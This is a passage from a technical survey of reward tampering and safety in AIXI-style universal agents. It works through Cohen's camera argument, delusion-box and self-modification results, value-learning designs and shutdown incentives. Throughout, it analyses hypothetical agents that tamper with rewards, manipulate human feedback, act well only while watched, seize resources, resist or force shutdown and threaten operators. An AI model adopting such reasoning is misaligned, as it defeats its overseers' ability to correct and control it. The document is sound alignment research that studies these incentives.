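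Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior gives a counterexample to the claim that AIXI must take control of its reward, because it can keep AIXI following any computable policy from which AIXI expects more than some small reward ε. Suppose the policy is "work honestly and never change the box's program", and honest work yields a reward of 0.5. AIXI then leaves the box alone forever, even though its hypotheses include the true world, in which using the box would double its reward. With the policy "set the reward to 1 at every step" and a matching prior, AIXI uses the box forever.

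So it is false that AIXI always tampers with its reward when it can, and also false that it never does. The counterexample doesn't show that tampering is unlikely under a prior someone would actually choose. The next argument is meant to show how an agent with ordinary beliefs would come to tamper.

### A number, a camera and a sheet of paper

In 2022 Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne published *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. Cohen explained the argument in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. The argument starts from the very generous assumption that people own a magic box whose screen always correctly shows how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1, so nobody has to define human values.

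People still have to get the number to the agent. They point a camera at the screen, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. After a while, at least two hypotheses explain every reward so far:

- The *distal* hypothesis is that the reward equals the number on the screen.
- The *proximal* hypothesis is that the reward equals the number the camera sees.

An agent that maximises the number on the screen has to improve the world, but one that maximises the number the camera records can just put a higher number in front of the lens. As long as nothing comes between the screen and the camera, the two hypotheses about which number is the reward make the same predictions, so more readings don't change their relative weights.

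The agent can separate them by holding up a sheet of paper with, say, 0.9 written on it while the screen shows 0.4.

| | Distal hypothesis | Proximal hypothesis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted reward without the paper | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Predicted reward with the paper | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The reward is 0.9, which refutes the distal hypothesis. From then on, the best plan is to control what the camera sees and stop anyone from interfering. Other hypotheses of the same kind hold that the reward is the signal in a wire or the value in a memory cell, and further experiments could distinguish between those too.

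The agent might not need to run the test. If a fly landed on the lens and made a 3 look like an 8, an agent that could also see the screen some other way would learn the same thing. Every such accident supports the proximal hypothesis, because in this set-up the camera determines the reward.

Cohen's interviewers asked whether people could teach the agent that the paper doesn't count, for example by holding up sheets of paper during training and pressing a button that cancels those rewards. But a slightly longer proximal hypothesis, that the reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody presses the button, also fits this training. Cohen thought that enough changes of this kind might make the proximal hypothesis so complicated that the agent would ignore it, and he wanted people to investigate this.

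### The six assumptions

Cohen and his colleagues did not present this as a theorem about every agent. Their conclusion depends on six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it takes into account what an experiment could teach it.
3. It doesn't start out believing that the distal hypothesis is far more plausible than the proximal one.
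4. The experiment costs little compared with what the agent could gain.
5. Some course of action would give the agent lasting control of its reward, and a very advanced agent would probably find it.
6. A very advanced agent would probably beat people in a contest for that control, if winning is possible.

AIXI satisfies the first two almost by definition, because it considers every computable hypothesis and its planning accounts for what each action would reveal. The third depends on its prior and its task. The others depend on what its actions can do and what the people around it do.

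The third and fifth assumptions seem the most open to doubt. Cohen concedes that the third fails for an agent that only plays chess. "I get reward when I win" is a very short hypothesis, while the proximal alternative has to describe a planet, a computer on it and the signal that reports a win. But if an agent already has to understand cameras and computers for its work, a hypothesis about the camera adds little to its model of the world.

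The fifth assumption is about the world, so analyzing the agent's equation cannot establish it. A machine that can only choose chess moves may have no way to take over anything. Internet access would give a machine far more options, but that doesn't prove that any of them would work.

### When is the experiment worth its cost?

Suppose honest work brings an average reward of $r$ per step, and $N$ steps remain. The agent gives the proximal hypothesis a probability of $p$, and the experiment costs it a total reward of $c$. If the test confirms the proximal hypothesis, suppose that the agent can then hold its reward at 1 for the rest of its life. Without discounting, the test pays if

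$$pN(1-r)>c.$$

In Cohen's example of a pointless test, the agent cares about only five more rewards and thinks one hypothesis is a billion times more likely than the other. With $r=0.6$, the expected gain from testing is about two billionths of a unit of reward. If instead the hypotheses were equally likely and 1,000 steps remained, the expected gain would be 200 units.

For AIXI, the probability $p$ depends on how long the hypotheses are. If the shortest program for the proximal hypothesis is $b$ bits longer than the one for the distal hypothesis, the odds against it are $2^b$ to 1. With $r=0.6$ and a test that costs one unit of reward, the test pays up to these limits:

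| Steps remaining | Largest $b$ at which the test pays |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 5 bits |
| 1 million | 18 bits |
| 1 billion | 28 bits |

A life a thousand times longer makes up for only ten extra bits in a hypothesis's length. So a designer who could make the proximal hypothesis 1,000 bits longer would stop the agent from testing it on any realistic timescale, which is roughly what happens in chess. But the few bits added by an extra button would hardly matter to a far-sighted agent.

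The calculation changes if people might catch the agent with the paper and switch it off. Call the probability of that $s$. Over a long life, the number of steps cancels out, and the test pays only if

$$s<\frac{p(1-r)}{r+p(1-r)}.$$

If the hypotheses are equally likely, the agent accepts up to a 25% risk of being switched off. If it gives the proximal hypothesis a 1% probability, it accepts a risk of at most about 0.7%. Looking further ahead doesn't help the agent, because it has more to lose as well as more to gain.

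An anonymous commenter who works on AIXI argued that trainers can give it a very bad reward whenever it tries something dangerous, much as adults teach children. The commenter was glad that AIXI isn't guaranteed to become nearly optimal in every environment, because trainers might then be able to keep it away from its reward signal indefinitely, though probably with great difficulty. But a child may learn "don't do this while anyone is watching", and AIXI could learn the same rule if it fits the punishments and isn't much longer than the rule the trainers intended.

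### From the camera to the rest of the world

Cohen argues that an agent that controls a camera would go on to protect it, because someone could still take the camera away or a comet could hit it. The agent would spend more energy even if that only raised the chance of full reward for the next million years from $1-10^{-6}$ to $1-10^{-7}$. People need some of that energy to grow food, and they would be competing for it with an agent smarter than they are.

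An interviewer asked why the agent wouldn't just edit its own memory, which sounds easier than taking over the world. Cohen answered that it might, but people would notice and shut it down, so the edit alone would not secure much reward. For the same reason, he doubted that a weaker agent would tamper openly, a pattern that had worried Yudkowsky in 2003.

Cohen thinks other AIs could not keep such an agent in check if they were reward maximisers too. The strongest agent could offer to secure maximum reward for all of them, and they would have no reason to refuse. Even two agents with exactly opposite goals would be in an unstable balance, because one slip would decide the outcome. But the weaker agents would need some reason to believe the offer. If they suspected that the strongest agent would discard them later, they might do better by reporting it, and none of the six assumptions rules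 this out.

### Do agents trained by reward seek reward?

The most discussed objection to arguments of this kind comes from Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers reward to other things. For example, it would rather get reward without eating pizza than eat pizza without getting reward. Training with reward need not produce such an agent. The training algorithm uses reward to adjust the agent's internal workings, and the resulting agent may value pizza rather than reward.

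Forming a hypothesis about reward is different from pursuing reward. A commenter on the 2022 argument gave the example of a monk who can predict that narcotics would feel better than any meditation. The monk may still refuse them because he also predicts that they would change what he cares about.

Cohen replied with the example of an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games. It can't know in advance what counts as success in the next game, so it must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what to aim for. The agent may be able to interfere with that observation, whatever we call it. Cohen also found it hard to believe that an agent could maximise reward much better than any person without trying to.

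Human evolution looks like a counterexample, because natural selection "rewarded" our ancestors for having descendants, yet few people try to have as many as possible. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and can only test people in real situations. It hasn't had time to adapt us to sperm banks, but a training algorithm with a model of the world could test an agent on situations before they happened.

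His reply is stronger for agents that must work out new goals than for agents with a narrow, fixed task. A later note on Turner's essay limits the analysis to "model-free policy gradient" methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly without having it search for plans that maximise reward. AIXI does search for such plans, and Turner agrees that, in theory, it maximises reward. The objection therefore affects whether the 2022 argument extends to trained neural networks, but not whether it applies to AIXI.

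### Would tampering shorten the agent's life?

Hutter had suggested in 2005 that AIXI would probably leave its reward signal alone, because hacking it was unlikely to help the agent survive. But in Ring and Orseau's set-up, a reward-seeking agent can fake only the reward and go on seeing the world exactly as it is, so tampering need not make it worse at avoiding danger. (The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they see, which can blind them to threats.)

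Ring and Orseau made their agents mortal to find out how a reward-seeking agent would use its clear view of the world. They put the agent's code inside the environment, where something could overwrite it. In a simple case, the only replacement is a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets its own box to show a reward of 0. An optimal agent gets a reward of 1 exactly as long as its original code is intact, so it behaves just like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code.

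This conclusion doesn't depend much on the simpleton. Suppose an agent has fixed its reward at 1 for as long as it lives and will receive 0 after it dies, whatever else it does. Its value is then

$$V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h)=\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k\,P^{\pi}_{\mu}(\text{alive at step }k\mid h).$$

If a reward-seeking agent can tamper perfectly with its reward, the only thing left for it to maximise is its chance of staying alive, with earlier steps counting for more. This is a theorem for an agent that knows its environment. Ring and Orseau thought it reasonable to expect the same of an agent that has to learn, but they didn't prove it.

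Hutter's view also changed. In 2016, Everitt and Hutter wrote in *Avoiding wireheading with value reinforcement learning* that reinforcement learning agents have an incentive to "shortcut the reward sensor". In 2021, *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, analysed when tampering becomes useful to an agent and how a different design might remove the incentive.

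In a 2024 lecture on the safety of superintelligence, Hutter conjectured that an agent that had tampered with its reward would go on preserving itself and acquiring power over resources, and he invited PhD students to prove or disprove this. The formula above supports the claim about self-preservation, at least for an agent that knows its world and controls its reward completely. It is harder to say whether the agent would also acquire resources, because doing so can be dangerous.

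Suppose an agent has fixed its reward at 1 and faces a one-in-a-million chance of death at each step. It could cut this chance to one in ten million by seizing more resources, but if it tried, there would be a 1% chance that people would immediately switch it off.

| Discount factor γ | Value of sitting still | Value of seizing resources |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 0.9999 | 0.9900 |
| 0.99999 | 0.909 | 0.980 |

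The far-sighted agent risks seizing resources, while the short-sighted one just keeps collecting its reward. If seizing them carried no risk, both agents would do it, since even the short-sighted one would gain a little safety.

Someone discussing the lecture online proposed the opposite conjecture, that a tampering agent might effectively commit suicide by rewriting itself into a simple loop that triggers the reward forever and needs almost no resources. But the loop couldn't think, so it couldn't defend itself. An agent that wants reward for a very long time would therefore do better to keep its abilities, unless it was sure that nobody would ever unplug the loop. The proposal also changes what the agent is maximising, which AIXI's equation does not allow.

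Hutter's conjecture can't be true in every computable environment. In some, nothing threatens the agent, so extra resources don't help it survive longer. In others, any attempt to acquire resources is fatal. A proof would therefore have to cover a narrower class of environments.

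## Does replacing reward with another goal give a guarantee?

AIXI has a motive to tamper with its reward because it maximises the reward it receives, however that reward comes about. One remedy is to keep AIXI's way of learning but give it a different goal. Researchers have proposed several such goals since 2011, and some provably remove the motive to tamper. But the proofs need assumptions that are hard to meet for an agent that considers every computable environment.

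### A utility function on histories

A utility function $u$ gives every possible history a score, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected score. For an agent with a lifetime of $m$ steps, this changes one term in AIXI's equation:

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m}u(a_1o_1\ldots a_mo_m)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1\ldots o_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The utility of the whole history replaces the sum of rewards. Heinisch described an early model of this kind in *Universal agents and utility functions*. The environment doesn't have to send a reward, because the designer writes the utility function $u$ into the agent. Ordinary AIXI is the special case in which the observations include rewards and $u$ adds them up.

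The new equation allows many more goals, but $u$ still depends only on what the agent does and observes. The agent can therefore still gain by tampering with its inputs, as Mennen (2012) noted in *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*. For example, if $u$ counts the days on which a kitchen camera shows clean worktops, the agent can score at least as well by taping a photograph of clean worktops over the lens as by cleaning.

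### Learning which utility function is right

In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed an agent called a value learner, which starts out unsure which utility function is the right one and treats its experience as evidence. It scores a complete history $h$ by

$$\sum_{U}P(U\mid h)\,U(h),$$

where $P(U\mid h)$ is the probability it would give to the utility function $U$ after living through $h$.

The forum essay *Value learners & wireheading* explains why the agent should score outcomes by its future beliefs rather than its present ones. Suppose a drone has to bring you a sandwich but doesn't know whether you are at home or at work. The two are equally likely, a correct delivery is worth 1, and finding out where you are subtracts 0.1 from the score. If the drone uses its present beliefs, either destination is worth 0.5 whatever it finds out, so finding out only lowers the score to 0.4. Dewey's agent uses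 its future beliefs, which makes finding out worth 0.9, so the drone does it.

The essay also points out that the sum over utility functions depends only on $h$, so it is itself a fixed utility function on histories. All the "learning" is in $P(U\mid h)$, the rule for what counts as evidence about values, and Dewey's definition leaves the designer to supply that rule. If the rule treats people's answers as decisive, the agent may do well by getting them to give a convenient answer. The essay suggests asking whether the agent would press a magic button that rewrites human brains. If it would, the design has a problem, even if the agent's only job is to pick out pictures of the digit 9.

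Dewey thought a well-behaved rule would stop the agent from deliberately making any one utility function more likely. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, showed that this is not enough. They call a learning process "unriggable" if the agent can't change, on average, which reward function it ends up with.

Their example of a riggable process is a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and accepts the answer as final. Being a banker brings a reward of 10 and being a doctor brings 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child asks the mother. The child would ask her even if doing so reduced the reward by 5, because the remaining 5 is still more than 1. Yet asking her would then be worse by 5 whichever career was right.

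An unriggable process can go wrong too. Suppose an agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss decides both its colour and its goal. If it plays white, it should want white to win, and likewise for black. Before the toss, the agent can take an action that swaps the goals but not the colours. Each goal still has probability 1/2, so the process is unriggable. But the agent swaps the goals, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

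Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stricter property. A learning process is "uninfluenceable" if the right reward function depends only on the environment, so that the agent can discover it but not affect it:

$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h).$$

They prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and they give a way to make any process uninfluenceable. Roughly, the agent adopts the reward function it would have learned if it had followed some fixed policy. This stops the agent from influencing which reward function it learns, but someone still has to choose $P(R\mid\mu)$, which specifies what people want in each possible world. If they choose it badly, the process can be uninfluenceable and still learn the wrong reward function.

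### Scoring the model instead of the observations

Hibbard, who had earlier proposed rewarding an AI for human happiness, took another route in *Model-based Utility Functions*. His agent first infers a model of its environment from its history and then computes utility from the internal state of the model. The model is the program $q$ that best explains the history, with a preference for short programs. If $z$ stands for a possible sequence of internal states of $q$, the utility of a history is

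$$u(h)=\sum_{z}P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z).$$

Hibbard got the idea from his dogs. He cares whether they are happy when he can't see them, and he judges this from his mental model of them. Deceiving his senses would not make the dogs happier, and it would make his model less accurate.

In one of his examples, a hidden switch keeps its position for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it guesses the next position correctly. It can watch the switch through a sensor, or override the sensor and choose its own observations, as with Ring and Orseau's delusion box. An agent that watches can be right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the fourth, so its average utility is 0.875 per step.

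| Utility depends on | Average if it watches | Average if it overrides the sensor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the sensor shows | 0.875 | 1 |
| The switch in the agent's model | 0.875 | 0.5 |

An agent whose utility depends on the sensor overrides it so that the reading matches the agent's guess. Hibbard's agent predicts from its model that overriding the sensor would not move the switch and would only make the switch's position harder to guess, so it keeps watching the switch.

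Hibbard acknowledged that he had shown this by examples but had not proved it for a broad class of agents. The agent's motive to keep observing its environment also depends on its need for information. If the environment holds no surprises and the agent has already learned an accurate model of it, the agent neither gains nor loses by deceiving itself.

A more serious difficulty is that the designer has to define the utility function before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard suggested giving it specifications, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", together with descriptions and pictures that the agent could match to something in the model. The match may fail, and he accepted that the method can't work in arbitrary environments. Yudkowsky had raised this problem with his gliders in the Game of Life. Hibbard relied on designers knowing enough about the physical world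 to write specifications that would match.

Hibbard's choice of a single best model would also give an agent that predicts with AIXI's full mixture a reason not to check its beliefs. Suppose such an agent gives 60% probability to a model in which John Smith is healthy and 40% to one in which he is ill. If it never visits him, it scores 1, because he is healthy in the best model. If it visits him, it expects to score only 0.6. Averaging the utility over both models gives 0.6 in either case and removes this incentive, but then the specification has to identify John Smith in every model. Hibbard's later *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that a model-based utility function has to depend on the entire history, because the model does.

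### Treating reward as evidence

In their 2016 paper, Everitt and Hutter kept the reward signal but changed its role. Their agent tries to maximise an unknown true utility function and uses the reward only to learn what that function is. They call this value reinforcement learning.

The agent takes one action $a$, which leads to a state $s$ of the world. A person looks at the state and gives a reward equal to its true utility. The agent sees this reward through a sensor, and the sensor may change it if the agent has tampered. The agent has two sets of beliefs:

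- $B$ predicts what will happen. $B(s\mid a)$ is the probability of reaching state $s$, and $B(r\mid s)$ is the probability of *observing* reward $r$ there.
- $C$ is about values. $C(u)$ is the probability that $u$ is the true utility function, and $C(r\mid s)$ is the total probability of the utility functions that give $s$ the utility $r$.

When the agent observes reward $r$ in state $s$, it discards every utility function that gives $s$ any other utility. The value of an action is the expected utility under the beliefs that remain:

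$$V(a)=\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\sum_{u}u(s)\sum_{r}B(r\mid s)\,C(u\mid s,r).$$

Without some further restriction, the agent is still an ordinary reward maximiser. Every utility function that is consistent with an observation of $r$ gives the state a utility of exactly $r$, so the formula reduces to the expected reward.

Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with a chess agent that considers two utility functions. The correct one, $u_1$, has probability 2/3 and assigns −1 to losing. The other, $u_2$, has probability 1/3 and assigns 1 to losing. Both assign 0 to a neutral position. The agent can choose whether to lose and whether to fix its sensor at 1.

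| Action | Reward it expects to observe | Value | Permitted by the condition below? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hold a neutral position | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Lose with an honest sensor | −1 with probability 2/3, otherwise 1 | −1/3 | Yes |
| Lose with the sensor fixed at 1 | 1 | 1 | No |

The unrestricted agent loses on purpose and rigs the sensor to report a reward of 1. A reward of 1 after a loss is conclusive evidence for $u_2$, the utility function that is easier to satisfy, so the agent becomes certain that people wanted it to lose.

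To prevent this, Everitt and Hutter let the agent take only "consistency preserving" actions. An action qualifies if, for every state it might lead to and every reward $r$,

$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s).$$

The rewards the agent expects to observe must match the rewards it believes are right for the state. After a loss, the agent gives a reward of 1 a probability of only 1/3. Fixing the sensor at 1 is therefore forbidden, because the agent would then expect to see 1 for certain. It holds the neutral position instead, since 0 is better than −1/3.

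The theorem takes two lines. Under the condition, the agent's average belief in $u$ after seeing the reward equals its belief beforehand, because

$$\sum_r B(r\mid s)\,C(u\mid s,r)=C(u).$$

Putting this into the formula for value gives

$$V(a)=\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s).$$

The agent's objective no longer includes the observed reward, so the agent can't gain anything by altering it. The agent can still learn. Deciding to open a fridge shouldn't change your estimate of whether there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should. Everitt and Hutter adapted this principle from *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015), a paper on agents that steer the learning of their own values.

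They also ran a small simulation with ten possible utility functions and rewards from −3 to 3. A reward maximiser always chose a state in which its sensor was stuck at 3. Under most settings, every action the restricted agent was allowed to take left the sensor accurate.

### What the condition costs

The designer doesn't have to list the forms of tampering, which is an advantage over a set of prohibitions. But someone has to construct $B$ and $C$ so that they agree whenever the sensor is accurate. Everitt and Hutter suggest starting from a few states in which people are sure the sensor is accurate and working out $C$ from the agent's predictions there. Two such states were enough in the simulation, where the list of utility functions was short. They left open how to do this for universal priors.

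The condition must also hold in *every* state with a probability above zero. A universal agent gives some weight to worlds in which any ordinary action breaks the sensor, so it might have no permitted actions. Everitt and Hutter assume it has at least one. They ask whether the condition could hold on average instead, but don't answer.

The theorem covers an agent that acts once and receives one reward. In the chess game with swapped goals, the agent's average beliefs stay the same but it still gains from manipulation, so a version of the theorem for many steps may need a stricter condition.

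Finally, tampering directly increases utility under some utility functions. One such function sets the value of a state equal to the reward the sensor shows. This is another form of the proximal hypothesis from Cohen's camera example, and it fits every reward the agent will ever observe, whether or not the sensor is accurate. Everitt and Hutter proved that the agent has no motive to tamper if none of its candidate utility functions depends on the state of the sensor, but a list of all computable utility functions would include many that do. They thought that such functions might start with too little weight to matter, but they did not prove it.

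Even with a suitable list, the theorem shows only that the agent gains nothing by tampering. In the chess example, the agent may hold the neutral position with its sensor stuck at 0, because it would observe 0 there anyway. It would then stop learning from its rewards.

### When expected utility is infinite

A designer who can choose any utility function might want one without an upper limit, such as the number of lives saved. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considered a simple setting where the agent gives some probability to every computable hypothesis that fits its data, and proved that the expected value of a computable utility function is then finite and well-defined only if the function has both an upper and a lower limit.

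The reason is that short programs can describe enormous numbers. A program 100 bits longer than another gets about $10^{-30}$ times its weight, but 100 bits are enough to write down $10^{10^{100}}$. If the longer program describes a world in which that many lives depend on the agent's next action, its contribution to the expected utility is still enormous. As programs get longer, the largest numbers they can describe grow faster than any computable function, while their weights shrink only exponentially. Infinitely many terms in the sum therefore have absolute value greater than 1, so the sum does not converge.

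*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extended the result to agents that act repeatedly, with utilities that depend on everything they perceive. If the utility has no upper limit, and a program can find histories whose utility exceeds any given bound, then the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined, so the agent can't compare policies. More experience doesn't help, because there are always programs that reproduce the agent's past exactly and then produce perceptions with enormous utility.

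De Blanc considered several ways to avoid this problem, including a smaller set of environments or a utility function that depends on more than the agent's perceptions. He thought a bounded utility function might be the simplest. AIXI's rewards and Hibbard's utilities are bounded, so they don't have the problem. But choosing a bound is a moral decision as well as a technical one. If saving $n$ lives is worth $n/(n+1000)$, the first million lives are worth 0.999 and the second million add only 0.0005.

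### AIXI with a general utility function

Even with a bounded utility function, an agent may have no best policy. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, an agent gets utility $1-1/t$ for first pressing a button at step $t$, and nothing for later presses. Waiting until step 10 gives 0.9, and waiting until step 100 gives 0.99. Waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that never presses the button gets nothing.

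They exclude such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous, which means that two histories that agree for long enough must have almost the same utility. They prove that a universal agent with a continuous utility function has an optimal policy. Discounted rewards meet this requirement. It rules out a goal such as "humanity never dies out", worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, because two histories can agree for a billion years before humanity dies out in only one of them.

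A general utility function also has to deal with hypotheses that stop making predictions. If the missing probability means that the agent has died, the designer must assign a utility to every history that breaks off. If it means ignorance instead, Wyeth and Hutter compute expected utility with a tool called the Choquet integral, which for utilities of zero or more is

$$\oint u\,d\nu=\int_0^\infty \nu(u\ge b)\,db .$$

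For a bounded utility, the Choquet integral equals the lowest expected utility among all the ways of filling in the missing probability. Suppose a policy leads to a utility of 1 with probability 0.4 and a utility of 0.2 with probability 0.4, so a probability of 0.2 is missing. If the worst possible continuation has a utility of 0.2, the integral is 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.52.

When rewards can't be negative and 0 is a possible reward, this gives the same value as the standard definition, because the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever. In other cases the two readings can lead to opposite choices. In Wyeth and Hutter's earlier example of a safe action that pays 1 and a risky one that pays 2, the standard value favours the safe action. But no reward in that environment is below 1, so the Choquet integral treats the missing probability as a continuation with rewards of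 1. Always taking the risky action is then worth 4/3, while the safe action is still worth only 1. Choosing the risky action on this basis would be a serious mistake if the missing probability really stood for death.

Some of AIXI's theoretical properties still hold when another goal replaces reward. Its predictions still converge for the actions it takes, since the mixture ξ doesn't depend on the agent's goal. Wyeth and Hutter also prove that if a program can approximate the utility function from below, a program can do the same for the optimal value under the Choquet integral. This result doesn't directly improve the earlier results on computing a nearly optimal policy. Wyeth and Hutter don't prove that the agent eventually does well in the true environment, and they remark that such guarantees are difficult to obtain for universal agents.

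### Would the agent learn what people want?

Each of these designs can remove a particular bad incentive, but none has been proved to give the agent the utility function people would want it to have. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proved that no agent can reliably learn the true reward if there are no limits on how the observed reward can be wrong.

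Their proof pairs each world with a mirror image in which every true reward $x$ becomes $1-x$, and the errors in the signal change so that the agent observes the same rewards. Suppose a household robot finds that standing in the shower gives it the maximum observed reward. Water may have damaged its sensor, in which case it should be baking cakes, or the shower reward may be correct and the cake reward faulty. Nothing the robot observes can distinguish the two worlds. Over 100 steps, its total true rewards in the two worlds add up to 100, so if it earns 80 in one, it earns 20 in the other. Its worst-case regret is therefore at least half that of the worst possible policy.

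A positive result therefore has to assume that some of the feedback is reliable. Everitt and colleagues consider worlds where certain states, such as the laboratory that built the robot, are free of errors and only a limited number of others are faulty. A Bayesian agent that tries to correct for the errors can still do almost as badly as possible, even in worlds without traps. Better information can help, for instance if the agent can learn the value of the shower from outside it.

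Hibbard suggested that people inspect the consequences of a utility function before giving it to a real agent. In the system he proposed in *Decision Support for Safe AI Design*, one program learns a model of the world without acting in it. The designers then run a proposed agent inside the model and explore the simulated future. The simulation need not be accurate, because it is meant to show the future that the agent expects to maximise its utility.

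Hibbard worried that the simulated agent might try to bribe its users by offering to work for them in the real world. So he designed it to care about nothing after a fixed date in the simulation, and he let nobody look at the results until the simulation had passed that date. He did not claim to have fully settled these issues, and he thought the greatest risk was that users would be tempted to let the system act for them. The method could expose a utility function that leads to an obvious disaster, but only if the learned model represents the people who would be harmed and somebody notices what happens to them.

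## Would a universal agent protect itself, rewrite itself or accept being switched off?

*Utility indifference*, an article on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, predicts, as Omohundro does, that an agent that plans ahead will by default resist being shut down once it understands how a shutdown would affect its goals. But whether AIXI avoids death depends on whether its rewards are positive or negative.

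### Death and the sign of the reward

Martin and colleagues interpret the probability missing from an environment's predictions as the agent's chance of death, and a dead agent gets the equivalent of zero reward forever.

If an agent can't die, adding a constant $c$ to every reward changes nothing about its behaviour, because the value of every policy rises by $c$. A mortal agent collects the constant only while it is alive, so the value of a policy becomes

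$$V^{\pi}_{\text{new}}=V^{\pi}+c\,A^{\pi}.$$

$A^{\pi}$ is the discount-weighted share of the future in which the agent expects to be alive. It equals the value of an agent whose reward is fixed at 1. A positive constant favours policies that keep the agent alive longer, and a negative constant favours policies that kill it sooner.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent has three options. Safe work gives a reward of 0.5 at every step. Dangerous work gives a reward of 0.8 at every step, but the agent has a 10% chance of dying before each reward. The agent can also jump off a cliff and die at once.

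| | Share of the future alive | Value with the original rewards | Value after subtracting 0.6 | Value after subtracting 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe work | 1 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Dangerous work | 0.474 | 0.379 | 0.095 | −0.095 |
| Cliff | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent works safely with the original rewards, takes the dangerous job if the designer subtracts 0.6 from every reward, and jumps if the designer subtracts 1.

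Martin and colleagues proved that AIμ, the agent that knows its environment, never takes an action that is certain to kill it immediately if rewards are never negative and some other action has a value above zero. They also proved that if all rewards are negative and such an action is available, AIμ takes one.

The first theorem covers only certain death, so it doesn't prove that the agent has a general instinct for self-preservation. If safe work yielded 0.3 instead of 0.5, the agent in the example would choose the dangerous job even with the original rewards.

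Both theorems also depend on counting a missing percept as a reward of zero. A designer could instead add an explicit death state with some other reward. If the missing probability represents ignorance, as in Wyeth and Hutter's alternative, the agent assumes the worst continuation the environment allows. Adding a constant to every reward then raises the value of that continuation along with all the others, so the agent's choices stay the same.

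### What AIXI learns about its own risk of death

AIXI has to estimate its risk of death from experience, but it can never experience its own death. Martin and colleagues model the chance of death as the amount by which an environment's probabilities for the next percept fall short of 1. They compare the true environment μ with a safe twin, which rescales μ's probabilities to add up to 1 and so leaves no chance of death. They proved that the weight AIXI gives a risky μ relative to its safe twin never rises, and that it falls whenever the agent survives a step that could have killed it.

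For example, suppose AIXI starts with even odds between a world that has a 10% chance of killing it at each step and an otherwise identical world that never kills it. It initially estimates a 5% risk of dying at the next step. Each step it survives multiplies the odds of the risky world by 0.9. After 50 steps, it gives the risky world a probability of about 0.5% and estimates its risk of dying at the next step at about 0.05%, although the risk is still 10% if it is in the risky world.

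This is correct Bayesian reasoning, because only about one in 200 agents in the risky world would last 50 steps, so most survivors are in the safe one. But a survivor in the risky world can't tell that it was lucky, so an agent that survives a dangerous shortcut becomes more willing to take it again.

Martin and colleagues also proved that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death goes to zero in the limit, whether the world is safe or risky. For a risky world this is partly a technicality, because the limit applies only to histories in which the agent survives forever, and with a constant 10% risk of death at each step those histories have probability zero. The result about relative weights matters more in practice because it applies from the first dangerous step.

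AIXI does not necessarily conclude that it can't die. In a world where one action is always safe and the other leads off a cliff, AIXI never jumps, so it never sees itself survive a risk. The safe action produces the same percepts in this world as in an otherwise identical one where the jump is harmless, so the relative weights of the two worlds never change. AIXI becomes sure that it will live as long as it keeps taking the safe action, but it may go on believing that the jump would kill it.

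### Negative rewards as a tripwire

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using the reward range as a safety device. If all rewards lie between −1 and 0, an agent has a motive to destroy itself as soon as it is competent enough to do so, instead of improving itself towards superintelligence. A clever machine might find a way round an ordinary tripwire's rule for when to shut it down, but with negative rewards it would use its cleverness to shut itself down.

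They acknowledge that a suicidal agent is a safety risk, and that a reasonably safe way for it to destroy itself is hard to design. For example, suppose the agent receives −0.5 at every step and has a discount factor of 0.99. It can ask its operators for a shutdown, which takes 100 steps, or wreck the building, which kills it after 10. Asking has a value of about −0.32 and wrecking the building about −0.05. The agent wrecks the building because its rewards don't account for harm to other people.

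The agent would also have a reason to prevent anyone from restarting it, for instance by destroying its backups or stopping the people who might use them. It could threaten its operators until they switched it off.

The suicide theorem applies to AIμ, which doesn't have to learn its environment. A learning agent that tries to kill itself and fails becomes more confident that it is in the safe twin, so it expects less from trying the same thing again. Losing power may also not count as death in the agent's model. If the agent expected to keep receiving negative rewards after being powered down, it would have no incentive to switch itself off.

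### Agents that can change their own code

Killing itself is an extreme way for an agent to change itself. In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) studied agents modelled on AIXI that can rewrite their own code, in environments that can read the code but not alter it. They compared the four types of agent from their work on the delusion box.

The Simpleton Gambit is a thought experiment used to test these agents. The environment offers the agent an extremely high reward if it turns itself into a "simpleton" that can only take one default action. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* explains that a utility maximiser would accept, because no other action brings as much reward. If the agent is mistaken about the offer, it ends up with very little and can no longer act to recover.

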